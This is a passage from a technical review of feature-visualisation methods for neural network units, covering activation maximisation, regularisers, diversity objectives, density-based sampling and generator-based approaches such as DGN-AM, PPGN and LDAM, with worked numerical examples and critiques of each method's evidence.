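Runs with identical seeds diverged because the networks used half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits and therefore has to round. Between 2,048 and 4,096, it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves it at 2,048, whereas adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and thousands of updates can amplify the resulting difference. In the face-area runs, the rounding affected the details of the picture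 more than its category.

### Fine texture and the choice of regulariser

Two runs can reach the same activation with different fine textures, because many changes to texture raise the activation but mean nothing to a person. Suppose an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the gradient averages 0.01 in size for each value. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant, yet a viewer would hardly notice the change. Moving only half of the values still adds about 7.5, and there are countless ways to choose the half.

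The amount of texture depends on how the program represents the image. Bladon and Bent built greyscale images from waves on a 64 by 64 grid. When they allowed colour, which triples the number of adjustable values, the activation of the face area rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but the picture changed a good deal, gaining a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Comparing only the activations would have made the result look stable.

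The order in which detail becomes available also matters. An earlier version compared runs that started at the full resolution of 256 by 256 with runs that started at 64 by 64 and moved up in stages. Starting small raised the ratio of the face area's activation to the average in the other regions from 3.59 to 13.33. The earlier version attributes this to the search settling on a broad structure before fine texture becomes available. With grey images, the staged method was not clearly better than staying at 64 by 64.

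Regularisers can determine how many objects the picture contains. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2016 that strong smoothing gave a single blurred object in the centre, while weaker smoothing tended to give repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They then designed a procedure that starts with the blurred object and updates the centre more than the edges. Its pictures look more like the training photographs, which usually show one central object, but the procedure favours that layout. A single ostrich in the middle is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds more strongly to one ostrich than to several.

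Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, describes regularisation as a "pre-interpretation", because it limits how a unit can appear even before anyone looks at the image. He recommends showing many images instead of one. That helps when the unit has several facets, but images made with the same regulariser share its bias, so a researcher has to change the regulariser to see what it contributes.

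### Collecting different images on purpose

Random starts cover the variety poorly, so some methods choose the starts. Nguyen and colleagues take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record 4,096 activations for each in a late layer of the network. They reduce these activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, and divide the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, which worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200, and start a run of activation maximisation from that average.

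For "bell pepper", the runs produced a single red pepper on white, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant. For "movie theater", they produced both rows of seats and the building from outside. For hidden units, the method clusters the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. The pictures hardly differed in the first two layers, but differed increasingly from the third layer on. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to anything underwater, or the clusters may have mixed several facets together. Two other visualisation methods did not show which explanation was right.

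The researcher sets the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures don't mean that the unit has ten facets. The starting images all come from a collection of photographs, so a preference absent from the collection gets no starting image. A run can also drift away from the facet where it began, as happened with the stuffed peppers. The method produces more varied pictures but doesn't estimate how much variety they miss.

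Another approach puts the variety into the objective. Cadena and colleagues optimise a batch of images together, maximising

Σ s(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + μ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum rewards activation, and the second rewards plausibility under PixelCNN++, a separate generative model. The last term is the smallest distance between any two images in the batch, measured in the activations of the layer before the unit. Using the smallest distance keeps the images from bunching together, whereas an average might not. Six images split evenly between two opposite positions of the stripes have an average separation of 108 degrees, the same as six evenly spaced images. Their smallest separation is 0 degrees, compared with 60 degrees for the evenly spaced images.

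A larger μ gives more variety but lower activation. Cadena and colleagues doubled μ repeatedly from 0.02 to 20.48 and, for each unit, kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above a threshold. They set the threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum for the model complex cell, and its six images then spread evenly over all positions of the stripes. For real network units they chose 90 per cent after looking at the pictures.

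Cadena and colleagues tested the 256 units of one layer in VGG-19, an image classifier. The diversity term increased the smallest distance between images in a batch by a factor of between 2 and 100, while reducing activation by no more than 10 per cent. A copy of the network with random weights did not show this effect, so the invariance came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle, and another to circles of many sizes and colours in the lower half of its receptive field. ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the same photographs, had far fewer units that responded to a texture regardless of its position. Cadena and colleagues say ordinary activation maximisation would have missed this difference.

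The hundredfold figure divides by the smallest distance in a batch made without the diversity term. If two of those runs ended at nearly the same picture, that distance is close to zero, which inflates the ratio. The images also spread out because the objective pushes them apart, so the proportion of each kind doesn't show how common that kind is, whereas draws from a tilted distribution would. The distances are between images in one batch, so they don't show whether a second batch would cover the same range.

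The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists further ways to increase variety, including blocking some of the network's paths during the backward pass, adding noise at every update, and maximising two units at once. For example, maximising "bird" together with "apron" gives a different picture of a bird from maximising it with "candles".

### Narrowing the search

Other methods try to make the images more natural by restricting what the search can produce. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues first looked at why older methods fail on recent networks. They used the method that optimises waves instead of pixels to maximise each of the 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer. The resulting images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do, unlike the images for older networks such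 as VGG.

Their method, MACO, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline against diffusion sampling, sets the magnitude (strength) of each wave to its average over a large set of photographs. Gradient ascent changes only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall. At each of 256 steps, MACO also adds a little noise and crops the image at random, on average to a quarter of its area.

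Fixing the magnitudes prevents a run from diverging, because the squared magnitudes determine the norm of the image, so the norm cannot grow. It also prevents fine texture from taking more than its usual share of the energy. But the activation can still have many peaks. Shifting an image sideways and wrapping it around at the edges changes only the phases, and so does rotating it by 180 degrees. Two runs can therefore put the same object in different places, or show different facets, with exactly the same magnitudes.

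Fel and colleagues made 500 images, one per class, for each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For ResNetV2's images, these classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of those made with MACO, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of those made with the older wave method. To test whether the images also help people, the team showed each of 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a class unit more. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, or by about 2 when a mask hid the areas that the search had changed least. The older method's images did not significantly improve the odds.

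These scores measure recognisability and usefulness, and none compares two runs for the same unit. In a further test, Fel and colleagues removed the mask, the random crops and the added noise one after another. The average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 while the images became less like photographs, which shows that the results depend strongly on the settings.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with distribution matching. It takes 50 reference images, either photographs of the class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most, and adjusts a random image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. Suppose one channel gives the values 4, 1, 3 and 2 at four positions, while the reference values, sorted and averaged, are 0, 0, 1 and 6. VITAL matches values by rank, so the targets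 become 6, 0, 1 and 0. The image moves towards one strong response instead of several moderate ones, which discourages repeated patterns. But ranking ignores where the values occur, and VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

Matching the reference photographs can also copy things that the unit ignores. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, ordinary activation maximisation for the class "llama" produced diamond-mesh fences, which often stand in front of llamas in photographs. That suggests the network uses the fence as evidence. A fence in a VITAL picture, however, could have come from the reference photographs. For hidden units, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that grass behind an animal does not enter the picture of an ear detector. The objective used for the main class-unit results includes neither these weights nor the class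 score. When Görgün and colleagues added the weights for "agaric", a mushroom, little but the cap remained. That picture may be closer to what the network uses, but it is harder to recognise.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the VITAL images made from it, and CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised 67 per cent, close to its 69 per cent for real photographs. For MACO, the figures were 29 and 13 per cent. VITAL also scored higher than the other methods in a study with 58 participants. For 90 hidden units, generated images were compared with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. VITAL's score means that one of its images beats one of these real images about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for MACO.

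Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised most of MACO's images, but in tests by Görgün and colleagues, even the network being explained recognised fewer than a third. At a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024, it recognised 2 per cent. The studies used different networks and image sizes, so their figures don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that MACO's results are sensitive to the set-up.

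Görgün and colleagues made images from three random seeds for every class, so they could have tested directly whether the images agreed, but they compared them only with class labels, real photographs or people's judgements. The 99.9 per cent accuracy implies that the three images nearly always belong to the same category. However, this agreement was largely built into the method, because all three images were made using statistics from photographs of that category.

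## Sampling from what the explained network has itself learned

Reference photographs make generated images easier to recognise, but they can add things that the unit ignores. A researcher can avoid this by taking the prior from the explained network, so that no other model or image collection shapes the result. Erhan and colleagues introduced both this approach and activation maximisation in 2009 and compared them on the same network.

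### Fixing one unit in a deep belief network

That network was a deep belief network, which learns a probability distribution over images and can generate new ones. It is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has two layers of units that are either on (1) or off (0), with weighted connections between the layers but none within a layer. Every combination of a lower layer v and an upper layer h has an energy

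E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ − Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ

and a probability proportional to exp(−E). Training sets the weights W and the offsets b and c. Because no connections run within a layer, fixing one layer makes the units of the other independent. Unit j of the upper layer is then on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ)), where aⱼ = cⱼ + Σ vᵢWᵢⱼ is its total input, so a program can draw the whole layer at once.

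Training starts with the lowest machine, which models the pixels. The second machine then models the first one's hidden layer, and the third models the second's. To generate an image, a program samples from the top machine and then draws each lower layer from the one above it.

To explain a unit, Erhan and colleagues ignore all the layers above it, so that its own layer and the one below form the top machine. They hold the unit at 1 throughout and start the other units at random values. They then use Gibbs sampling, alternately sampling each of the two layers given the other. Every 100 rounds, they pass the current state down to the pixels and keep the resulting image. If the chain mixes well, the images should follow p(x | h = 1), the model's distribution over images when the unit is on. Erhan and colleagues concede that the chain sometimes doesn't mix well.

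By Bayes's rule, p(x | h = 1) is proportional to p(x) p(h = 1 | x). This is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and s(x) = log p(h = 1 | x). Activation maximisation instead maximises the unit's total input, which makes a difference once the unit is almost certain to be on. Raising the total input from 5 to 50 increases the search's objective tenfold, but it raises the probability only from 0.993 to nearly 1, so the image becomes less than 1 per cent more likely to appear as a sample.

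### When the search and the samples agree

Erhan and colleagues also use Bayes's rule to work out when the two methods should give the same picture. Rearranged, it reads

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x)

Since p(h = 1 | x) rises with the unit's total input, activation maximisation searches for the image with the highest ratio p(x | h = 1)/p(x). If almost all samples with the unit on are the same image, x⁺, the ratio is close to zero everywhere else, so the search must end at x⁺, which is also the average of the samples. More generally, the two methods should give similar results when p(x | h = 1) is concentrated enough compared with p(x). Erhan and colleagues note that the network's nonlinearities could easily violate this condition. For layers above the first, the forward pass also only approximates p(h = 1 | x).

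When the condition fails, the ratio can favour an image that the model almost never generates. Suppose a model can produce only three images, and the unit detects a horizontal stroke:

| Image | p(x) | p(h = 1 given x) | p(x given h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole 7 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.921 |
| A whole 1 | 0.499 | 0.05 | 0.077 |
| The stroke alone | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

Activation maximisation returns the stroke because it is the image most likely to activate the unit. The sampler returns a whole 7 about 92 per cent of the time and the stroke about 0.3 per cent of the time. Both results are correct, but only the first separates the stroke from the rest of the digit.

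### Digits and small patches of photographs

The experiments showed much the same contrast. Erhan and colleagues trained one set of networks on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and another on 100,000 natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They trained without labels because the sampler no longer works once a deep belief network is fine-tuned as a classifier. They also applied activation maximisation to stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs and have no equivalent sampler.

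For each unit, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the activations had something close to a single peak. They also gave each unit's pattern to the other units in the network. After they corrected for units that respond to almost everything, each pattern mostly activated its own unit, so the agreement between starts did not come from one generic picture that activates every unit.

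The samples looked like whole training examples. For the natural patches, all the samples for a unit showed much the same pattern. For the digits, each unit had one or two kinds of sample, so the average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. The optimised images were sharper and looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, since a sample also contains contributions from other units. They call the methods complementary. The viewer has to work out which examples contain the feature shown in an optimised image, or which feature a set of samples shares.

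Erhan and colleagues compared both methods with an older technique that adds up the patterns detected by the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit. This technique seemed to find only parts of the features that activation maximisation found. They made all these judgements by eye and say they had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

The agreement disappeared when the images were modestly larger. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single maximum, and the samples fell into so many groups that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images. Later classifiers take much larger images, and some of their units, such as the "bell pepper" one, clearly have several facets. The 2009 result is therefore weak evidence about whether restarts will agree in a large image classifier. Its sampler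 also cannot be reused there, because a classifier has no layers that generate an image from the top down.

### Reading class scores as a density

A classifier's scores can supply a density instead. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, build on earlier work that defines a joint probability for an image x and a class i from the class score fᵢ(x):

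p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total of the exponentials over all images and classes. Applying Bayes's rule to this definition gives the softmax probabilities that the classifier already outputs. Summing over the classes gives a density for the image alone, p(x) = Σ exp(fⱼ(x)) / Z. The image's energy is −log Σ exp(fⱼ(x)), and images with lower energy are more probable. This density exists only if Z is finite. Scores that grow without limit can make Z infinite, but restricting pixels to their valid range prevents this.

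The gradient of log p(x | y = i) is simply the gradient of fᵢ(x), because Z does not depend on the image. A Langevin sampler for a class can therefore use the classifier's own gradient. Without the noise, the same update is activation maximisation, which finds modes of the classifier's implicit density. The score also splits into two parts:

fᵢ(x) = log p(y = i | x) + log Σ exp(fⱼ(x))

The first part measures how confident the classifier is in the class. The second is the log-density of the image, up to a constant. Maximising a class score therefore includes a prior, which maximising a probability leaves out. This might help explain why *Feature Visualization* got better pictures from scores than from probabilities, but only if the implicit density is higher for plausible images.

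### The same predictions with a different density

Classification training does not guarantee that the density implied by a network's class scores matches the data distribution. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding the same function g(x) to every class score. The factor exp(g(x)) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, so the predictions and the usual training loss don't change. However, the implicit density is multiplied by exp(g(x)) and rescaled, so a suitable g can turn it into almost any other density.

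Suppose a classifier gives both a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Both images then have a "dog" probability of 0.982 and the same implicit density. If g is 0 for the photograph and 10 for the noise, the scores for the noise become 15 and 11, and its "dog" probability is still 0.982. But the noise is now about 22,000 times as probable as the photograph under the implicit density. A sampler would be far more likely to produce the noise, and a search that maximises the "dog" score would also favour it. Adding g would not affect a search that maximises the probability of "dog".

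Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are, on their own, no evidence of how a classifier tells classes apart. A hidden unit's activation is not arbitrary in the way a class score is, because adding the same function to every unit in a hidden layer would usually change what the later layers compute. But a researcher who explains a hidden unit with a prior built from the class scores still has to account for g.

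Srinivas and Fleuret also reinterpret the methods that improve activation maximisation's pictures. Image priors pull the search towards natural images, and random shifts add a kind of structured noise. They see the result as biased sampling from the implicit density. On this view, a recognisable dog may show that the classifier has learned something about what dogs look like, but not which features it uses to recognise them. Because the sampling is biased, how often a picture appears across runs does not estimate its probability.

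The objection shows that the density could be arbitrary but leaves open whether it is in a particular trained network. Gradients in ordinary classifiers often have clear structure, and Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that standard training happens to bring the implicit density closer to the distribution of real images.

### Training that constrains the density

One reply to the objection is to train the density as well as the predictions. The joint log-probability of an image and its label is

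log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which g leaves unchanged. Training a joint energy-based model (Grathwohl and colleagues, 2020, cited by Srinivas and Fleuret) also uses the second term, log p(x). An arbitrary g would now make the training images less probable, so training penalises it. However, log p(x) contains Z, and the usual way to estimate its gradient requires samples from the model throughout training, so a poor sampler can distort the density that the model learns.

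Srinivas and Fleuret avoid sampling by using score matching, which fits the gradient of the log-density instead of the density itself. For each training image, it minimises

trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖²

The trace adds up the curvature of log p along every pixel value. Minimising it favours a peak at the training image, while the second term favours a small gradient there. Computing the trace exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the method estimates it from how much the class score changes when a little random noise is added to the image. If noise lowers the score, the image probably lies near a peak. Without a further penalty, the procedure tends to put an infinitely sharp peak on every training image, so the objective also includes a small penalty on the square of the trace.

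They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Improving the match between the implicit density and the data made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, while worsening it had the opposite effect. With the settings in the main experiment, accuracy fell from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent, although other settings did better. A researcher who retrains a classifier this way is also explaining a different network from the original. Score matching covers only the neighbourhood of the training images, so it may leave high-density regions of noise far from them.

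Another reply relies on adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters each training image to make the classification error as large as possible, and the network learns from the altered image. This makes the network robust to such changes. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies in which activation maximisation gave more recognisable pictures for networks trained this way than for ordinary ones. They conjecture that adversarial training and score matching have similar effects, because both tend to limit how steeply a network's outputs change near the training images.

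However, the algebra behind the shift objection also applies to adversarial training. If the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, adding g to every logit changes neither the predictions for the altered images nor the loss. Unlike joint training, robust training therefore does not rule out an arbitrary density. The argument for using a robust classifier as a prior is based on the images it produces.

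### Generative inference

Toosi and Miller use trained classifiers in this way to model visual perception. Their method, generative inference, takes the gradients that normally adjust a network's weights during training and uses them to adjust its activations or its input image instead. Toosi and Miller explain in *Generative Inference* that this requires no separate generative model. The main paper is *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, a preprint from October 2025.

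Toosi and Miller (2024) describe an early version in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*. They gave a robust ResNet-50 a Kanizsa square, in which four notched discs make people see the edges of an undrawn white square. The method repeatedly added an adjusted error signal to the activations in early layers, and edge-like patterns appeared where people see the square. With Rubin's vase, which people can see as a vase or as two faces, the network trained on objects produced vase-like patterns, while a network with the same architecture trained on faces produced face-like ones.

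The later version has an objective called Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion, or PGDD. Toosi, in *Generative Inference Demo*, describes it as moving away from a noisy representation of the input. Let x₀ be the starting image and F(x) the activations of a chosen layer. The program adds noise n to x₀ once and records the target F(x₀ + σn), where σ sets the amount of noise. It then computes

L(x) = mean of [F(x) − F(x₀ + σn)]²

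and updates the image by

x ← P[ x + η∇L(x)/‖∇L(x)‖ + κz ]

Here η is the step size, κ sets the amount of fresh noise z, and P keeps the image within a set distance of x₀ and within the valid pixel range. Because the gradient is added, the difference from the noisy target grows. Without the initial noise, L and its gradient would both be zero at x₀, so only the fresh noise could start moving the image.

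The direction in which the image moves can depend on the initial noise. Suppose a layer with two inputs computes F(x) = (3x₁, x₂), the image starts at (0, 0), and the noisy copy is at (0.03, 0.05). The gradient of the squared difference is proportional to (−0.54, −0.10), so the image moves mainly towards negative x₁, the input the layer is more sensitive to. If the noise has the opposite sign, the image moves the other way. Since both signs are equally likely, a linear layer gives no consistent push towards plausible images. In a real network, any such push must come from the nonlinearities.

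PGDD adds noise at every step, but it works more like a noisy search near the starting image and does not truly sample from the network's learned distribution. It fixes the length of the gradient step and sets the noise separately, which breaks the balance between the two that Langevin sampling needs. Even a correct Langevin sampler for L would favour images whose activations differ from those of one noisy copy, and such images are not necessarily probable.

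Toosi and Miller do offer a theoretical link between recognition and generation. In *Illusions as Features* (2024), they argue that the error signal in a robust network approximates the gradient of log p(x | y), and the 2025 preprint derives a related result under stated assumptions. Bayes's rule shows what the approximation requires:

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − ∇log p(x)

The classification gradient, on the left, is close to the gradient of log p(x | y) only where the last term is small. That term could be large for a noisy or unusual image.

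The dependence on training data is better evidence that the patterns come from what the network has learned. In *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration*, networks trained on collections of objects produced the Kanizsa illusion under PGDD, while networks trained only on faces or scenes did not. According to Toosi (2025), the result for objects also held for three other architectures. The comparison shows that training data affects the result, but not that the method produces images in proportion to their probability.

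The result also depends on the objective. Another objective, "increase confidence", moves the image away from the class that the network initially ranks least likely. Toosi reports that for the Kanizsa square, this class was "trolleybus", and moving away from it changed the network's top answer from "plectrum" to "lampshade", with higher confidence. The objective did not specify "lampshade", so that result reflects the network, but the answer was still wrong despite the higher confidence.

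Software details can also change the method. *Differences Between Reference Code and Current Implementation*, a note published with a version of the demo for faces, lists several departures from the reference code. The demo updates the image in the first iteration, which the reference code skips, and uses a different loss for "increase confidence". The note calls the first difference critical but does not measure its effect.

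Neither objective explains a chosen hidden unit. To explain one, a researcher would have to put the unit's activation into the objective. The method would then become a noisy form of activation maximisation that stays near its starting image. Toosi mentions "surprising applications of PGDD in mechanistic interpretability" but gives no details.

The 2024 conference paper reports no test of restarts and no comparison with activation maximisation, and the abstract of the 2025 preprint mentions neither. The nearest evidence is Toosi's observation that PGDD and "increase confidence" produced distinct patterns from the same starting noise, so neither pattern can be assumed to be the one image that the network's prior favours.

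## Generator networks and Langevin sampling

A separate generator network can keep the images plausible without relying on what the network being explained has learned. The search then changes the generator's input code h instead of the pixels of the image G(h).

### Searching over codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), call this method deep generator network activation maximisation, or DGN-AM. At each update, the program decodes the current code into an image and runs the explained network on it to get the activation s(G(h)). It then computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, as in an ordinary search, and passes it back through the generator to find how each number in the code should change. In symbols,

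∇ₕ s(G(h)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓ s(x)

where J lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. The program moves the code a short way along this gradient and decodes again. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

Suppose a unit has the activation 3x₁ + 4x₂, and a generator turns one number h into the image (h, h). The pixel gradient is (3, 4), so the gradient with respect to h is 3 + 4 = 7. With a step size of 0.1, both pixels rise by 0.7, whereas a pixel search would raise them by 0.3 and 0.4. Every image the generator produces has two equal pixels, so the result cannot show that the unit gives more weight to the second pixel. The activation is now 7h, which has no upper limit, so the search still needs a bound or a penalty.

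The generator in DGN-AM turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image of 227 by 227 pixels, which has 154,587 colour values. Small changes to the code can move any image in at most 4,096 independent directions, less than 3 per cent of those available when changing pixels directly. This rules out most of the noise patterns that a pixel search can find. Nguyen and colleagues explain in their 2019 survey that a change to the code also alters many pixels together, which makes the updates more coherent.

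Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to rebuild photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The training rewarded it for matching the photograph's pixels and CaffeNet features, and for fooling a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on different layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole image, gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region, so nothing in the code determines whether the picture shows one robin or four.

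A generator may still produce poor images from codes unlike those it was trained on. DGN-AM therefore keeps each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of real photographs, and subtracts 0.005 times the code's length from the activation. Nguyen and colleagues chose the weight of this penalty, the step size and the number of updates by random search, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

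They also tested how much of the result came from the generator. They trained three classifiers with 2,000 classes each, half with ordinary photographs and half with altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs had their quarters rearranged, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, while the units for ordinary classes often produced coherent, sharp and naturally coloured pictures. The generator was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the classifiers.

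The generator produced the best pictures for CaffeNet itself, worse ones for GoogLeNet and the worst for a 50-layer ResNet. A poor picture of a ResNet unit may therefore reflect a mismatch with the generator, or a weak gradient after so many layers, rather than what the unit has learned.

DGN-AM is still optimisation rather than sampling, because it adds no noise and its generator has no probability distribution over codes to sample from. Like other optimisation methods, it can also produce much the same image from different random starts. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the result was usually a close-up of one plant against a green background. These images resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most, but photographs chosen at random from the class varied far more.

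### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017), turned this search into approximate sampling by adding a learned prior over codes and some noise. The update of a Plug and Play Generative Network, or PPGN, is

h ← h + ε₁∇log p(h) + ε₂∇log p(y = c | h) + ε₃z

The ε₁ term moves the code towards plausible images of any kind, the ε₂ term raises the classifier's probability for class c, and the ε₃ term adds Gaussian noise. To explain a hidden unit, the method takes a softmax over all the channels at the unit's position and uses the unit's share as the probability.

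The gradient of log p(h) comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ² from its input. When σ is small, (R(h) − h)/σ² approximates the gradient. The denoiser moves a noisy value towards where clean values are common, which is the direction in which the density rises. For example, if the clean values follow a standard Gaussian, the true gradient at h is −h. With σ² = 0.01, the best denoiser returns h/1.01, so the formula gives about −0.99h.

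An exact Langevin sampler would set ε₁ and ε₂ to the same value, ε₃²/2. At any finite step size, it would also need an accept-or-reject step, which rejects some moves to keep the chain's distribution correct. That step requires the density, but the autoencoder supplies only its gradient. PPGN therefore accepts every move, and it sets the three multipliers separately. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* acknowledges that this introduces a bias, but reports a better balance between quality and diversity.

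Many earlier methods follow from the same update with one or more terms set to zero. The table lists the multipliers in the order ε₁, ε₂, ε₃. For the methods with an autoencoder, ε₁ multiplies R(h) − h, so it also includes the factor 1/σ².

| Method | What the updates change | Multipliers | What the pictures looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation without a prior | Pixels | 0, 1, 0 | Unrecognisable |
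| Activation maximisation with decay | Pixels | λ, 1, 0 | Little variety |
| DGN-AM | Code | λ, 1, 0 | Much the same from different starts |
| PPGN-x | Pixels | 1, 10^5, 25.6 | Increasingly blurred, with little change over hundreds of steps |
| PPGN-h | Code | 10^−5, 1, 10^−5 | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | 10^−5, 1, noise as in training | Better and more varied, with the fastest movement |
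| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | 10^−5, 1, 10^−17 | Best quality, with slightly slower movement |

PPGN-h uses a separate autoencoder for codes, which apparently modelled them poorly. In the joint versions, the generator and CaffeNet together act as the autoencoder. The generator decodes the code into an image, and CaffeNet processes the image to produce a new code. Joint PPGN-h adds noise to the image, an intermediate layer and the code, in both training and sampling.

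The version that gave the best pictures adds almost no noise. With ε₂ = 1, a Langevin sampler would need noise with a variance of 2, but the variance here is 10^−34, which is a standard deviation of 10^−17. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps at most about 16 significant digits, so adding 10^−17 to a number near 1 leaves it unchanged, and the noise can change only code values very close to zero. According to Dalalyan's analysis, a chain with so little noise behaves like a search for the mode.

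Even so, this chain moved between pictures much faster than DGN-AM, which Nguyen and colleagues ran with the same tiny noise for comparison. The only difference was the learned prior. The movement therefore probably comes from the autoencoder interacting with gradient steps that never shrink, not from the noise. Raising the noise often made the pictures worse and didn't necessarily speed up the movement. A smaller ε₁ made the chain move faster, while a larger one pulled the pictures towards generic images. The results show that the method produces varied images, but not that it produces each kind as often as the target distribution would.

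The long-chain comparison also put DGN-AM at a disadvantage. Its original settings, with few updates and a shrinking step size, produce good single pictures but do not allow a long run. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a constant step size, and the resulting pictures looked slightly worse than those in the 2016 paper.

MS-SSIM, a score of how similar the images within a class are, averaged 0.23 for PPGN and 0.10 for real photographs, so the generated images were less varied. In 829 of 1,000 classes, the generated images were more varied than the photographs in the least varied real class, but this is a lenient test. Another classifier recognised 59.6 per cent of the generated images, compared with 76.1 per cent of the photographs. These measurements do not include DGN-AM, so the claim that PPGN's images are more diverse than DGN-AM's rests on comparing pictures by eye.

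For some of those pictures, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded every image whose class probability was below 0.97, and chose 400 of the rest at random. The filter removes images that the target distribution may produce often. Successive images in a chain are similar, so the 2,000 images amount to far fewer independent samples. Elsewhere they kept only the last image of each 200-step chain. This avoids the similarity between successive images, but variety across chains can come from their different starting points, so it does not show that any one chain moves between modes.

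The variety of the samples helps explain a unit even if their frequencies are wrong. Earlier work had identified one hidden unit in CaffeNet's architecture as a face detector. For this unit, the chains produced human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. The houses suggest that the unit might respond to some buildings by mistake, which a single picture of a face would not reveal.

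### Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, returned to pixels and used noise large enough to matter. Their method, Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization or LDAM, aims to sample from

P(x) ∝ exp( [s(x) + Σ λᵢRᵢ(x)] / T )

Each Rᵢ is a regulariser that is higher for more acceptable images, and T is the temperature. If the bracketed expression is 3 higher for one image than for another, the first image is about 400 times as probable at T = 0.5, 20 times at T = 1 and 2.7 times at T = 3.

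Lowering the guidance strength β in the tilted distribution brings back the ordinary images of the prior, whereas raising the temperature T in LDAM weakens the regularisers too, so the picture dissolves towards noise. Jiang and colleagues use this by letting the user raise T until the picture breaks up and then lower it so that a different picture can form.

One regulariser is the squared-pixel penalty. The other is a discriminator that learns to distinguish real images from the sampler's, and its score for "real" serves as R(x). During training, the program runs the sampler until this score passes 0.9, updates the discriminator on a batch of half generated and half real images, and repeats. The discriminator learns to reject the sampler's current artefacts, but each update also changes R(x) and therefore the chain's target distribution.

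The user can adjust the discriminator's weight. At zero, the images for a digit classifier show which pixels raise or lower a score. As the weight increases, they look more like handwritten digits. A high weight tends to confine the sampler to one kind of image, so Jiang and colleagues reduce it during exploration. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the discriminator made the objects more recognisable but the images less varied.

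As in PGDD, the settings can upset the balance between gradients and noise. LDAM rescales some gradients to a fixed length, adds momentum (part of each update carries over to the next), and lets the user choose the step size and the noise. Jiang and colleagues state that their method is guaranteed to cover the space of activating images eventually, though they give no precise time limit. That guarantee depends on keeping the balance between gradients and noise.

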